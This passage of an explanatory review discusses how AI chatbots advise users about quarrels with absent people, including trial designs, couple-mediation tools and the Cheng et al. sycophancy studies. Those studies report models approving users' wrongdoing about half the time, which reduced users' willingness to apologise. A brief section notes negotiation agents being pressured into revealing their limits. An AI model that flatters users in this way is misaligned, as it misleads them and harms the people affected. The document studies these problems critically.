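| Asked about half the statements | 6.35 or 7.43 | 1.21 or 1.15 | 6.65 or 7.00 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 7.55 |

Random guessing would get about 3 right. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but the people who imagined their partner's day did detectably worse when measured by the average distance between their predictions and their partner's answers. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. Predictors who asked about half of the statements did no better than the first group on the other half.

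Predictors' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. It didn't differ detectably between the groups, and predictors believed on average that they had got nearly 14 answers exactly right when they had got about 6. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by Epley and Eyal, likewise concludes that asking the other person is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one. So a user's feeling surer after a chat is little evidence that her reading improved.

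None of these experiments involved a chatbot. Discussing a friend's message with a chatbot is more like imagining the friend's view than asking for it, because the user learns nothing new from the friend, though the chatbot may add general knowledge that the user lacks. Asking may also help less in a quarrel. People have little reason to hide what they think about consumer goods, but a friend asked "are you angry with me?" may well say no even if they are.

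### AI tools that involve both people

The system in *ASIDE* uses AI to draft guesses about what each partner felt during an argument, for both partners to correct. Zhang, He and colleagues recruited ten couples who had saved a text argument from more than a week earlier. Each partner first wrote privately about their main concern and strongest emotion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then used these notes and the chat log to divide the argument into 5 to 12 moments and suggest what each person felt at each one. The guesses appeared as thought bubbles above two cartoon figures.

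Each partner first accepted, changed or rejected the guesses about their own feelings, then did the same for the guesses about the other person. Neither could see the other's edits until both had finished. They then watched the scene together and went through cards that showed what one partner had felt next to what the other had assumed.

The order of questions matters in paired reports. In a pilot version, people interpreted their partner first, and some wrote down their own feelings instead of their partner's. Thinking about the partner also softened some people, so what they later reported about themselves no longer matched how they had felt in the argument. Zhang, He and colleagues therefore had everyone report their own feelings first.

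Participants accepted 65% of the model's guesses about themselves, changed 30% and rejected 6%, even though the model had both partners' notes and the whole argument to work from. Some of the changes may have been only to the wording, and participants may have accepted some guesses that were plausible but wrong. One participant felt that the model had made the argument sound harsher than it was.

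When the guesses were about their partner, participants accepted 69% and changed or rejected 31%. These totals don't show whether they corrected the right ones. Suppose 35 of 100 guesses are wrong and participants alter 31. If they alter only wrong guesses, they accept 4 wrong ones. If they alter guesses at random, they accept about 24 wrong ones. The cards pair each person's confirmed feelings with the other's reading, so they could be used to check this, but the study doesn't report an accuracy score.

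The study does report participants' confidence in their understanding of their partner's perspective. On a seven-point scale, the median rose from 4.17 to 5.33 over the hour-long session, and 15 of the 20 participants became more confident. Some of this increase may have been justified, because they answered the second questionnaire after seeing what their partner had written. One woman learned that "let's cool down for a bit" had meant a short pause, when she had expected a long silence. But there was no comparison group, so an hour spent calmly rereading the argument might have raised confidence as much. If the increase came from seeing the partner's own words, the couples might also have achieved it by writing their answers on paper and exchanging them.

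Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, studied a chat app for use during an argument instead of after it. The app detects verbal aggression in a message before it is sent and suggests a rewording. Users can also ask it to help them understand their own feelings and needs and their partner's. The app is based on Nonviolent Communication, a method that asks people to describe what happened, how they feel, what they need and what they would like, without blame.

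Eighteen couples tried three versions of the app in simulated and real conflicts. The most empathetic version significantly changed both behaviour and thinking, while a neutral version changed only behaviour in the simulated conflicts. In real conflicts the neutral version worked better in some ways, apparently because people have less attention for long guidance during an argument. Gentler wording is a benefit in itself, but a couple can argue more politely and still misunderstand each other. To test whether the app improves understanding, researchers would need to compare what each partner thinks the other feels with what the other reports, with and without the app.

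### The trial that would answer the question

A brief search found no study that scores AI-assisted readings of another person against that person's own report, though one may exist. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) comes close. It compares the emotions that four language models infer from people's descriptions of an experience with the emotions those people reported, but the models interpret the descriptions directly rather than helping a user do so. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) is also related, as it examines how well people express empathy after practising with AI. Participants rated themselves more favourably than the language models rated them, but neither rating came from the person who needed the empathy.

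The missing trial could work like this:

1. Pairs of friends, partners or colleagues join, and each person consents separately to questions about their messages.
2. When one of them gets a message she finds hard to read, she forwards it to the researchers. They immediately ask the sender, in private, how annoyed or hurt she was and what she meant.
3. The recipient gives her own reading on the same scales and says how sure she is.
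4. Chance decides whether she then discusses the message with a chatbot, rereads the conversation alone for the same length of time, or asks the sender.
5. She gives her reading and confidence again. Some weeks later, both people answer questions about the relationship.

If researchers asked a sender only about her awkward messages, she would soon guess that her friend was worried. They should therefore also ask about ordinary messages chosen at random. The answers would show how often a short reply means anything, which would help judge a chatbot that treats most short replies as signs of trouble.

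Comparing the chatbot group with the rereading group would show whether the chatbot adds anything beyond a few minutes' thought. The group that asks would test how well the finding from *Perspective Mistaking* holds when an honest answer might be awkward. The trial could also include a chatbot that helps the user write a neutral question to her friend, such as whether the friend would prefer to talk by phone. This may be the most useful thing a chatbot can do here, because the friend's answer would provide information that neither the user nor the chatbot has.

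With about 400 pairs in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 on the error in people's readings. If the senders' reports have a spread of 2.5 points and the guesses scatter by about 2 points around the model's predictions, it could also detect a rise in *t* from 0.40 to about 0.56. Three groups would need 1,200 pairs, many more than in the studies of couples described above, but tools for running such a trial exist. *Dyadic* (2026) describes a research platform on which two people chat by text or voice. The platform can suggest up to three replies to one of them, based on the last 20 messages, and show survey questions in the chat.

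The follow-up matters because reading someone correctly doesn't always help the relationship. *Reading thoughts and feelings in other people* (Blanke and Riediger, 2019) cites research from 1995 in which less accurate partners were more satisfied with their relationships. Perhaps some passing irritations are better left unnoticed. A user may also read her friend correctly and still refuse to apologise. Accuracy is therefore a separate result to report alongside how both people fare.

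### Can the other person's answer be trusted?

The friend who reports 3 may be hiding how she felt. If she was really at 9 and didn't want a fuss, the chat moved the woman's guess from one point off to exactly right, but the trial would record her error as growing from five points to six. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because a chatbot that makes people suspect more annoyance will look worse than it is whenever senders tend to understate theirs. The coefficient *t* is safer because it depends only on differences between senders. If everyone understates their annoyance by the same amount, *b*₀ comes out too high by that amount, but *t* doesn't change. Researchers can encourage honesty by promising not to pass answers on, and can compare the answers with later behaviour, such as whether the friend accepts a new date.

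People also misremember, and sometimes don't know what they think or feel. Eyal and colleagues accept both as limits of asking them. Random errors in the senders' reports make readers look less perceptive than they are. If 70% of the variation in those reports reflects real differences in feeling, a true *t* of 0.5 would be measured as roughly 0.35. This affects every group alike, so it doesn't favour the chatbot or the alternatives, but it does make an effect harder to detect. Asking within minutes, as in step 2, should reduce the error. People asked after a week, as in the *ASIDE* study, may report what they wish they had felt.

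The friend's report has faults, but it is hard to replace because an outside judge who reads the messages has the same problem as the chatbot. Her report is also more reliable on some questions than on others. She is the best authority on whether she meant to end the conversation, but a less reliable one on whether her tone was cold.

#### Consent and safety

A user can paste a friend's message into a chatbot without telling her, but researchers can't ethically question the friend without her consent. Zhang, He and colleagues obtained consent from each partner separately, and either partner could end the session for both by withdrawing. Chun and colleagues want future versions of their tool to ensure mutual consent and to remove sensitive details on the user's own device. Even when both partners consent, one may agree only because the other insists, which is easier to spot if researchers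 screen each partner separately and in private.

In some relationships, contacting the other person could be dangerous. A man who monitors his partner's phone might learn from a researcher's question that she has been discussing him with a chatbot. The *ASIDE* study excluded couples with partner violence or severe distress, because revealing both people's feelings at once could create risks that the researchers weren't equipped to handle. They also planned to pause a session for five minutes if it became heated, and to end it and give details of support services if it got worse. They didn't have to do either in any of the ten sessions. They recommend that future tools let partners withhold particular answers, and that the tools privately flag signs of coercion and stop the joint viewing.

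These exclusions are right, but they mean that a trial with paired reports can't show how well chatbots handle messages from an abusive partner. With such messages, wrongly reassuring the user could do far more harm than wrongly alarming them, and "just ask him" could be terrible advice. Researchers would have to study this another way, such as by having domestic violence specialists assess chatbots' answers to realistic written cases.

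#### Who volunteers

The couples in the *ASIDE* study had an average age of 23 and were still together, and both partners were willing to spend an hour on an old argument. One participant said this willingness already solves half the problem. Such couples probably misread each other less badly than pairs in which one person refuses to talk, and they may be more honest with researchers.

Such a sample leaves out the people who matter most for judging the harm a chatbot can do. If a user wrongly decides that her friend is manipulative and ends the friendship, the two will never sign up for a study of friends. Researchers can reduce this bias by recruiting pairs, such as new flatmates or colleagues, before anything has gone wrong, and by having both people agree at the start to keep answering separately even if they fall out.

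## How advice treats the person who is absent

Researchers can't easily recruit a friend whom a user has dropped, but they can study the kind of advice the user got before ending the friendship. They can count how often models side with the user in a quarrel, and test whether this changes what users intend to do about the other person.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did both. They first sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama:

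- 3,027 ordinary requests for advice;
- 2,000 posts about quarrels from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole;
- 6,560 statements that mention harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

Another language model checked whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The measure is

endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + replies that explicitly withheld approval).

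People post on the Reddit forum when they aren't sure whether they behaved badly, and other members vote on whether they did, which provides a human standard for comparison. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by design. On average, the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. The news site The Decoder describes one case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

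On ordinary requests for advice, people approved of the user's actions 39% of the time, and models averaged 48% higher. On the harmful statements, models approved 47% of the time. The article's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. These differences seem to be in percentage points, since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. If so, models approved of about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests, more than twice the human rate.

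The 87% covers only replies that took an explicit position, so it doesn't mean that models approved of nearly everything users told them. Most replies to two of the three sets took no explicit position. The typical model took one on 885 of the 3,027 ordinary requests (29%) and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements (22%).

The Reddit test also detects only one kind of mistake, which is approving of people the forum judged wrong. A model that condemned every user would get a perfect score of 0%, though it would be a terrible adviser. A model that approves of 51% of posters judged wrong and 95% of those judged right can partly distinguish good behaviour from bad. It would get the same score as a model that approves of 51% of both groups and can't distinguish them at all. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of sycophancy before a model's release. Such an audit would need posts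 from both groups, or developers could pass it by making their models disapprove more often.

The rates may also be out of date. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, and Huang and colleagues found that some companies' newer models break rules against flattery and undue deference much less often.

### Feeling in the right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a randomly assigned reply that either approved or disapproved of the behaviour. In the last experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

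Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table shows the average rating after the approving reply minus the average after the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
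| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. After statistical adjustment, the 95% interval was 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. The widths of these intervals imply effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.26. So the approving chatbot changed how right people felt more than how willing they were to repair things with the other person.

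Participants also wrote messages to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though participants did not have to send it.

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a detectable difference to either outcome, although people trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI. The effects were larger among people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the approving chatbot as "fair" or "honest" even when it had only repeated their own view. They also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so a company that chose by ratings would again pick the version that left people less willing to apologise.

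Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people, in a preprint of the same title. The published version adds the experiment with human and AI labels and changes the headline figure for the models from 50% to 49%.

### A study that found no extra blame

In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with other people. In a separate preregistered study with 1,099 people, they tested whether this could be because people think worse of someone after discussing a quarrel with a chatbot that agrees with them. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

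The two studies differ in what they compared, what they measured and which conflicts they used. Cheng and Lee worked on both, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. The second study's size doesn't obviously explain the different results either. If it had two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.17, which is smaller than both effects in the live chat.

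#### Disapproving or neutral

The first study compared approval with disapproval, while the second compared it with a neutral chatbot. Suppose people rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right before any chat. A disapproving chatbot lowers this to 4, and approving and neutral chatbots both leave it at 5. The first comparison would then show a 1-point difference, due entirely to disapproval, and the second would show none.

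Suppose instead that people start at 4, the disapproving chatbot leaves them there, and the approving and neutral chatbots both raise them to 5. The two comparisons give the same results as before, but this time both approval and neutrality inflated people's opinion of themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating phrases from their neutral chatbot's replies, but a reply with neither praise nor objection can still seem like permission.

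To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could ask people both before and after the chat how much they think they are in the right. They could also add a group that thinks about the conflict again without a chatbot, to measure how opinions change from that alone.

#### Being right and blaming someone else

Someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. The woman in the opening example might decide that cancelling dinner was reasonable because she was ill, and still think her friend had good reason to be disappointed. She would then score higher on being in the right but no higher on blaming her friend. She might also feel less need to apologise, which would be a loss for her friend if the friend wanted an apology.

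Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice focused more on the user and was less considerate of others than advice from the neutral and challenging versions. So a chatbot can leave the absent person out of its advice without turning the user against that person.

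#### Which conflicts people discussed

Cheng and colleagues chose imagined dilemmas on which a crowd and GPT-4o disagreed, and asked people in the live chat to recall similar conflicts. The preprint describes these examples as ambiguous and fairly minor, which leaves people room to change their minds. When someone is already sure who is at fault, approval may add little. A fair comparison of the two studies would use the same conflicts and all the outcome questions from both.

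### What the crowd doesn't know

The Reddit voters, like the models, heard only one side of each quarrel. Their verdict is useful because the poster could present a favourable account and still lost the vote. But the other person might have told them about an earlier agreement that would change the verdict, or might not have minded the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgements from paid online workers, who hadn't heard from the other person either. The similar results make it less likely that Reddit's particular norms explain the gap.

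The live chat had no such verdict because participants discussed their own conflicts, and some of them had probably behaved well. If a disapproving chatbot persuaded someone to apologise to a flatmate who had been stealing her food, the study's measure would record this as greater willingness to repair the relationship. A chatbot that disapproved of everyone would get more apologies from people whether or not they owed one.

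Willingness to apologise is also a poor measure of how the other person would fare. She might never receive the apology, or might want the rent money instead. To find out, researchers would need to collect her own report, as the previous section describes.

### What developers' rules ask

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people who aren't giving the instructions. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024.

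Both documents start with whose instructions the model should follow. The constitution lists Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users, and calls them *principals*. The Model Spec has a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's own rules first, developers' instructions second, and users' instructions third. If a user pastes in an angry note from a neighbour, the neighbour has no authority under either document, and the model should treat any demands in the note as information.

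The neighbour's interests still count, because the constitution asks Claude to use good judgement about the well-being of people who aren't principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. For conflicts between a user's wishes and other people's well-being, the constitution compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Claude should also weigh harms against benefits, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible the harms are, and privacy is one of the values it should consider.

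The Model Spec protects outsiders mainly through specific limits. The model shouldn't help users commit violence, for instance, or give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Other rules may help absent people indirectly. One is that the model shouldn't be sycophantic. Another, which OpenAI added in October 2025, is that it should respect users' real-world ties. This newer rule is meant to protect users from isolation and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it could also help a friend whom the user might otherwise neglect.

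Both companies revise these documents, and a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Three ways to count a neighbour

Suppose a man hears thumping through his ceiling most nights and asks a chatbot to help him complain to the landlord about the woman upstairs. He has three options, each with invented scores for how much it would benefit him and how much it would harm her.

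| Option | Benefit to him | Harm to her |
|---|---|---|
| Letter that accuses her of harassment and asks the landlord to evict her | 8 | 6 |
| Letter that lists the dates and times of the noise | 7 | 3 |
| Friendly note through her door | 5 | 0 |

A chatbot could treat the neighbour's interests as a *limit on harm*. It would rule out any option that harms her too much, then recommend whichever of the rest is best for the user. If *U* is the benefit to him, *H* the harm to her and *L* the limit, it would choose the option *a* that maximises

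*U*(*a*), provided that *H*(*a*) ≤ *L*.

With a limit of 5, the chatbot rules out the accusing letter and recommends the list of dates. The friendly note would harm her by 3 points less and benefit him by only 2 points less, but the chatbot doesn't count harm below the limit.

Her interests could instead be a *weight against the user's*. The chatbot would then maximise

*U*(*a*) − *w* × *H*(*a*),

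where *w* is how much a point of harm to her counts compared with a point of benefit to him. If *w* is below ⅓, the accusing letter wins. Between ⅓ and ⅔ the list of dates wins, and above ⅔ the friendly note does. This method responds to small harms as well as large ones, but someone has to choose *w*. The man might also object to a chatbot that quietly gives him weaker help because of what it assumes about his neighbour.

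A chatbot could also treat her side as a *viewpoint to raise*. It might mention that she may not know how far the sound carries, ask whether he has spoken to her, and then help with whichever option he prefers. He might realise that he will meet her on the stairs for years, and see more value in the friendly note than he had before. But he might still choose the accusing letter, and then raising her viewpoint would not have protected her.

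Developers can combine these methods. The constitution's contractor example and the Model Spec's rules on violence and privacy are limits, while the constitution's list of costs and benefits is closer to a weight. None of the passages above tells a model to raise the absent person's viewpoint in a private quarrel, though a model that avoids sycophancy might do so. Raising it would address the omission that Cheng and colleagues found in approving replies, and would leave the decision to the user.

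However, the chatbot would have to present the upstairs woman's side as a possibility, because it has no information about why she makes noise. Saying that she must have a toddler would be as much a guess as calling her inconsiderate. Eyal and colleagues found that imagining another person's perspective doesn't make people's guesses more accurate.

### How far to rely on the user's account

The harm in the table also depends on facts the chatbot can't check. The accusing letter is fair if the neighbour is stamping on the floor to drive the man out, but if the noise comes from a faulty pipe, the letter could make her lose her home for no reason.

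In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle claims they can't verify. They use "trust" to mean acting on such a claim, and don't assume that a model has feelings about its user. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate 2,000 conversations, each with two alternative replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on the user's claim.

The conversations cover nine kinds of situation. In one, "third-party stakes", the request affects a particular other person and the model has only the user's account of that person. The ten outlines for this situation include a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour, a note to a child's teacher and a letter about a rental deposit. In an outline for another situation, someone in a dispute wants help interpreting what the other person wrote, which is close to the case of the cancelled dinners.

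In one example, a user wants a reference letter for a young person he mentored at a community garden, and asks for it to mention that the applicant handled the seed money honestly. The trusting reply offers to emphasise the applicant's integrity with the money. The other reply offers to mention that the applicant managed the money, but leaves out the judgement about honesty, which only the user can vouch for. A trusting letter about the neighbour might state that she plays loud music every night. A more cautious one might state that the man heard loud music on six dates and ask the landlord to look into it.

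The cautious letter may help the man nearly as much, because a landlord can check dates more easily than a general accusation. It also gives the neighbour something specific to answer. That is an advantage over refusing to help, which would protect her but leave him to deal with the problem alone.

Lasnier and colleagues also adjusted this behaviour by adding a learned pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it processed the user's message. In all six models tested, adding the pattern made replies rely more on the user's claims, and subtracting it made them rely less. A language model judged which replies were more trusting, and it agreed with human judgement in 78% of 60 comparisons.

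A developer could in principle use this method to make a model more careful with accusations. But the adjustment isn't specific to accusations, so it might also make the model rely less on an honest user's account of her own symptoms. The study measured how much replies relied on the user, not which letters landlords or neighbours considered fairer. It also didn't measure how much the other person stood to lose, so it can't show whether models become more cautious as the stakes rise.

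### Assistants built around one person

Assistants rely on one person's account partly because of how developers build them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, describe a *single-user assumption*, in which an assistant organises its information and authority around one main user. The usual chat format has a single role for human input, labelled "user". Training teaches the model to produce a good answer for that user, and often reduces people's preferences to one overall score. Neither the format nor the training represents a second person who wants something different.

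An assistant built for one person often comes to involve others. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies from 2023 to September 2026 and found five ways this happens.

| How others become involved | Example |
|---|---|
| Several people use the same assistant | A family shares one account |
| The assistant deals with others for its user | It negotiates with another person |
| Separate users share underlying systems | Two users' sessions store data in the same place |
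| The user's data contains information about others | Emails and messages mention friends and colleagues |
| Microphones or cameras pick up people nearby | A note-taking tool records everyone in a meeting |

The review groups the resulting risks into five domains. Assistants can mix up who is speaking or interrupt at the wrong time. They can reveal one person's information to another. They can coordinate a group badly, for example by planning a trip that ignores one traveller's wishes. They can obey someone who has no authority over the matter, or act against the person they represent. They can also disrupt social life, for example when people start monitoring each other through a shared chat history.

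The friend with the curt message appears through information in the user's data. Judging by the review's counts, researchers seldom seem to study people in her position. The review identified 118 risks and classified the people involved in them 123 times. Eight of those classifications were for people who appeared through information in someone else's data, and 56 were for people who used or worked with an assistant directly. The review doesn't list one-sided advice as a separate risk domain.

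These counts show what researchers have written about, not how often each problem occurs. Chen and colleagues also looked only for studies that described a risk, so their review doesn't show how the harm to other people compares with the benefits. Of the 118 risks, 94 had some evidence from the study itself, such as an experiment or interviews. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of the 118 and had only proposed one for another 70.

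#### Gossip and privacy

In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something about an absent person that isn't common knowledge and usually suggests that the person has broken a norm. They argue that chatbots can gossip in this sense even though they have no motives or feelings. Their main example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Other chatbots later answered questions about him with unsupported criticism of his character and journalism.

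Roose is a public figure, and he learned what chatbots were saying about him because readers sent him screenshots. A friend whom a chatbot calls manipulative in a private conversation will probably never know. The chatbot based the accusation on the user's account of her, and she can't correct either. Krueger and Osler also point out that companies design chatbots to feel personal and friendly, which resembles the closeness people feel when they gossip. That may make an unfounded judgement of the friend easier to accept.

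A chatbot can also use private information in ways a human confidant usually can't. Chen and colleagues describe research in which assistants with access to someone's messages, emails and calendar combined scattered details to infer sensitive facts about other people. For example, a friend might mention a clinic in one message and a day off work in another without expecting anyone to connect the two. More simply, shared accounts can expose private questions. In one study, people's questions about a disagreement later came up in a direct confrontation with the person they had asked about.

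Most remedies that researchers have tested control what an assistant records or passes on. Some filter out the voices of people nearby, and others check whether a particular recipient should see a piece of information. These controls don't stop a user from typing a friend's secret into a chat. Banning this completely would make relationship advice almost impossible, since people can't explain a quarrel without describing the other person. A more modest rule would let the assistant use what it learns about the friend to answer the current question, but not store it or use it to infer things the user hasn't asked about.

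### Loyalty to the user

The man with the noisy neighbour may badly need the chatbot's help. He might never have written a formal complaint, while the landlord handles them every week. If the chatbot keeps defending the neighbour, he could end up with a weak letter and keep losing sleep. The chatbot also has no information about the neighbour except what he has told it, so it is partly guessing at any interest of hers that it weighs against his.

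An assistant that isn't firmly on its user's side can also be easy to exploit. Chen and colleagues describe how the other side in a negotiation could pressure a user's agent into revealing its limits or making concessions. Putting the user's instructions and private limits first helped, but researchers had to balance this protection against the risk that the agent would refuse too many reasonable requests. Loyalty matters even more in abusive relationships, where a woman whose partner controls her money, for example, doesn't need a chatbot to explain how he might see the situation.

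People usually defend one-sided help by saying that someone else will speak for the other side. A lawyer can argue only for her client because the court also hears from the opponent. A landlord who receives a complaint about a neighbour may ask the neighbour for her version. But nobody speaks for the friend who sent a curt message, because the user can end the friendship straight after the chat.

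Agreeing with a user isn't always loyal, either. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, and the participants who called an approving chatbot "objective" seem to have believed they were getting one. If the woman wants to keep her friend, an assistant that talks her out of an apology she owes has failed her as well as the friend. A loyal assistant could at least tell her that it has heard only her side.

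### Consideration for the absent person

The absent person's interests matter in their own right because she bears some of the consequences without having agreed to anything. The woman upstairs could lose her home over a letter she has never seen. A popular chatbot that always takes the user's side also affects far more quarrels than a friend who does the same, usually with nobody in the conversation to object.

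The main objection is that a chatbot has as little evidence for sympathizing with the absent person as for criticizing them. Its sympathy may soften a letter that should have been severe, which would hurt a user who told the truth. Users who expect a lecture may also leave out their own mistakes, which would make the advice worse for everyone. Some may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

These problems are most serious for a chatbot that weighs her interests against the user's, because it has to estimate harm, which it can't do from one person's account. They matter less for a limit that covers only grave harms, such as a false accusation of a crime, or for a letter that reports only what the man heard and when. He can send that letter whether or not he is right about the cause, and if the noise comes from a faulty pipe, the landlord has the dates he needs to find it.

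## Counting gains and losses to people outside the conversation

Suppose a landlord who gets a clear, dated complaint sends his only plumber to that flat first. Another of his tenants, whose complaint was vague, then waits another week. If researchers had randomly given chatbot help to half of the landlord's tenants, her longer wait would make the chatbot look better by widening the gap between tenants with help and those without.

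### A benefit that is only a transfer

Competition for jobs can produce the same error on a larger scale. Suppose 200 equally good applicants compete for 100 jobs, and researchers randomly give half of the applicants AI help applying. Employers hire 60 of the helped applicants and 40 of the others.

| Applicants | Hired if nobody has AI help | Hired if half have AI help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
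| 100 with help | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 100 without help | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| All 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Subtracting 40% from 60% gives a gain of 20 percentage points. But the help moved ten jobs from one group to the other and created none. The subtraction counts each of those jobs twice, once as a gain to the helped group and once as a loss to the comparison group. If a careers service acted on the result and gave everyone the same help, half the applicants would get jobs, as before.

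The formula for the average effect in the British advice trial works only if a person's result doesn't depend on who else gets help, an assumption statisticians call *no interference*. This is reasonable for the British trial because its participants were mostly strangers. If one of them fell out with her sister after a chat, nobody in the hobby group would probably feel worse. The trial could therefore estimate the effect on users correctly without counting the effect on the sister.

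Spillovers can also benefit other people. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect her classmates, so a trial that compares her with unvaccinated classmates underestimates the vaccine's benefit. A trial of AI help could underestimate its benefit in the same way if a user passes a useful explanation on to a friend in the comparison group.

### Randomising in two stages

To measure spillovers, researchers need some places where nobody gets help. They first randomly choose what share of people in each place will get it, such as none, half or everyone, and then randomly choose those people. The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the theory in 2008, mainly for infectious diseases. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that for these diseases, the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect others usually fails.

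Let *M*(1, *s*) be the average result of people with help in places where a share *s* gets it, and *M*(0, *s*) the average result of people without help in the same places. *M*(0, 0) is the average where nobody gets help. The effects are then

direct effect = *M*(1, *s*) − *M*(0, *s*),

spillover = *M*(0, *s*) − *M*(0, 0),

total effect = *M*(1, *s*) − *M*(0, 0) = direct effect + spillover.

In the job example, the direct effect is 60% − 40% = 20 points, which is all that an ordinary trial can measure. The spillover is 40% − 50% = −10 points, so the total effect on a helped applicant is 10 points. None of these describes the whole town. For that, Hudgens and Halloran define an *overall effect*, which averages over people with and without help:

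overall effect = *s* × *M*(1, *s*) + (1 − *s*) × *M*(0, *s*) − *M*(0, 0).

With half the applicants helped, this is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% − 50% = 0.

The calculation assumes that help in one place doesn't affect people in another. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* states this as a condition that people have contact only within their own group. If helped applicants also take jobs in a town where nobody gets help, *M*(0, 0) falls and the harm looks smaller than it is. For online jobs, there may be no separate places to compare.

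Researchers already use this method for help other than vaccines. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that first set what share of households in each village would get a health programme, varying it between villages, then chose the households. The researchers thought families might pick up new habits from their neighbours. A university could similarly test a companion chatbot by varying the share of students in each hall of residence who get it. If users stopped visiting their neighbours, students without the chatbot would be lonelier in halls where many others had it.

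### The French job-placement trial

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crepon, Duflo and colleagues tested intensive job-search help in a two-stage experiment. People rather than AI provided the help, but it included tasks that job seekers now give to chatbots, such as writing a CV and preparing for interviews. The participants were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work for a long time. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets in France into 47 groups of five similar markets. Within each group, they randomly assigned which market would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people.

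After eight months, people who were offered the help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policies. By twelve months the gain had disappeared. Crepon and colleagues concluded that part of the gain had come from making other eligible job seekers worse off, and that the programme brought very little net benefit.

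In a presentation with the same title, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) reported preliminary results separately for men and women who were unemployed at the start. The table shows changes in the share with a stable job after six months, in percentage points.

| Effect | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +5.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Spillover | −3.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Total | +1.2 | +2.4 | +1.9 |

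An ordinary trial of men would have shown a 5-point gain in stable employment, a clear success given that only about 17% of men had a stable job without the programme. But most of that gap arose because men in the programme areas who weren't offered help did worse than men in areas without the programme. Compared with men in areas without the programme, those offered help gained only 1.2 points, and the interval of roughly −1.3 to 3.7 includes zero. The results for women showed no sign of a harmful spillover, which surprised the researchers.

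The spillover estimate for men is also imprecise, with an interval from about −7.0 to −0.8. Spillovers are harder to measure than direct effects because they require comparisons between places, and even a large trial covers few places. The harm was greater where jobs were scarce, which suggests that help with applications may look most effective in a recession, when the people helped are most likely to get jobs that others would have had.

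### When everyone can write a good cover letter

AI help with job applications can also affect other people by making applications less informative. Tailoring a cover letter used to take time, so sending a tailored one was what economists call a *signal* that the applicant was serious about the job. Once a chatbot can write such a letter in seconds, an employer learns less from it, even when the applicant wrote it herself.

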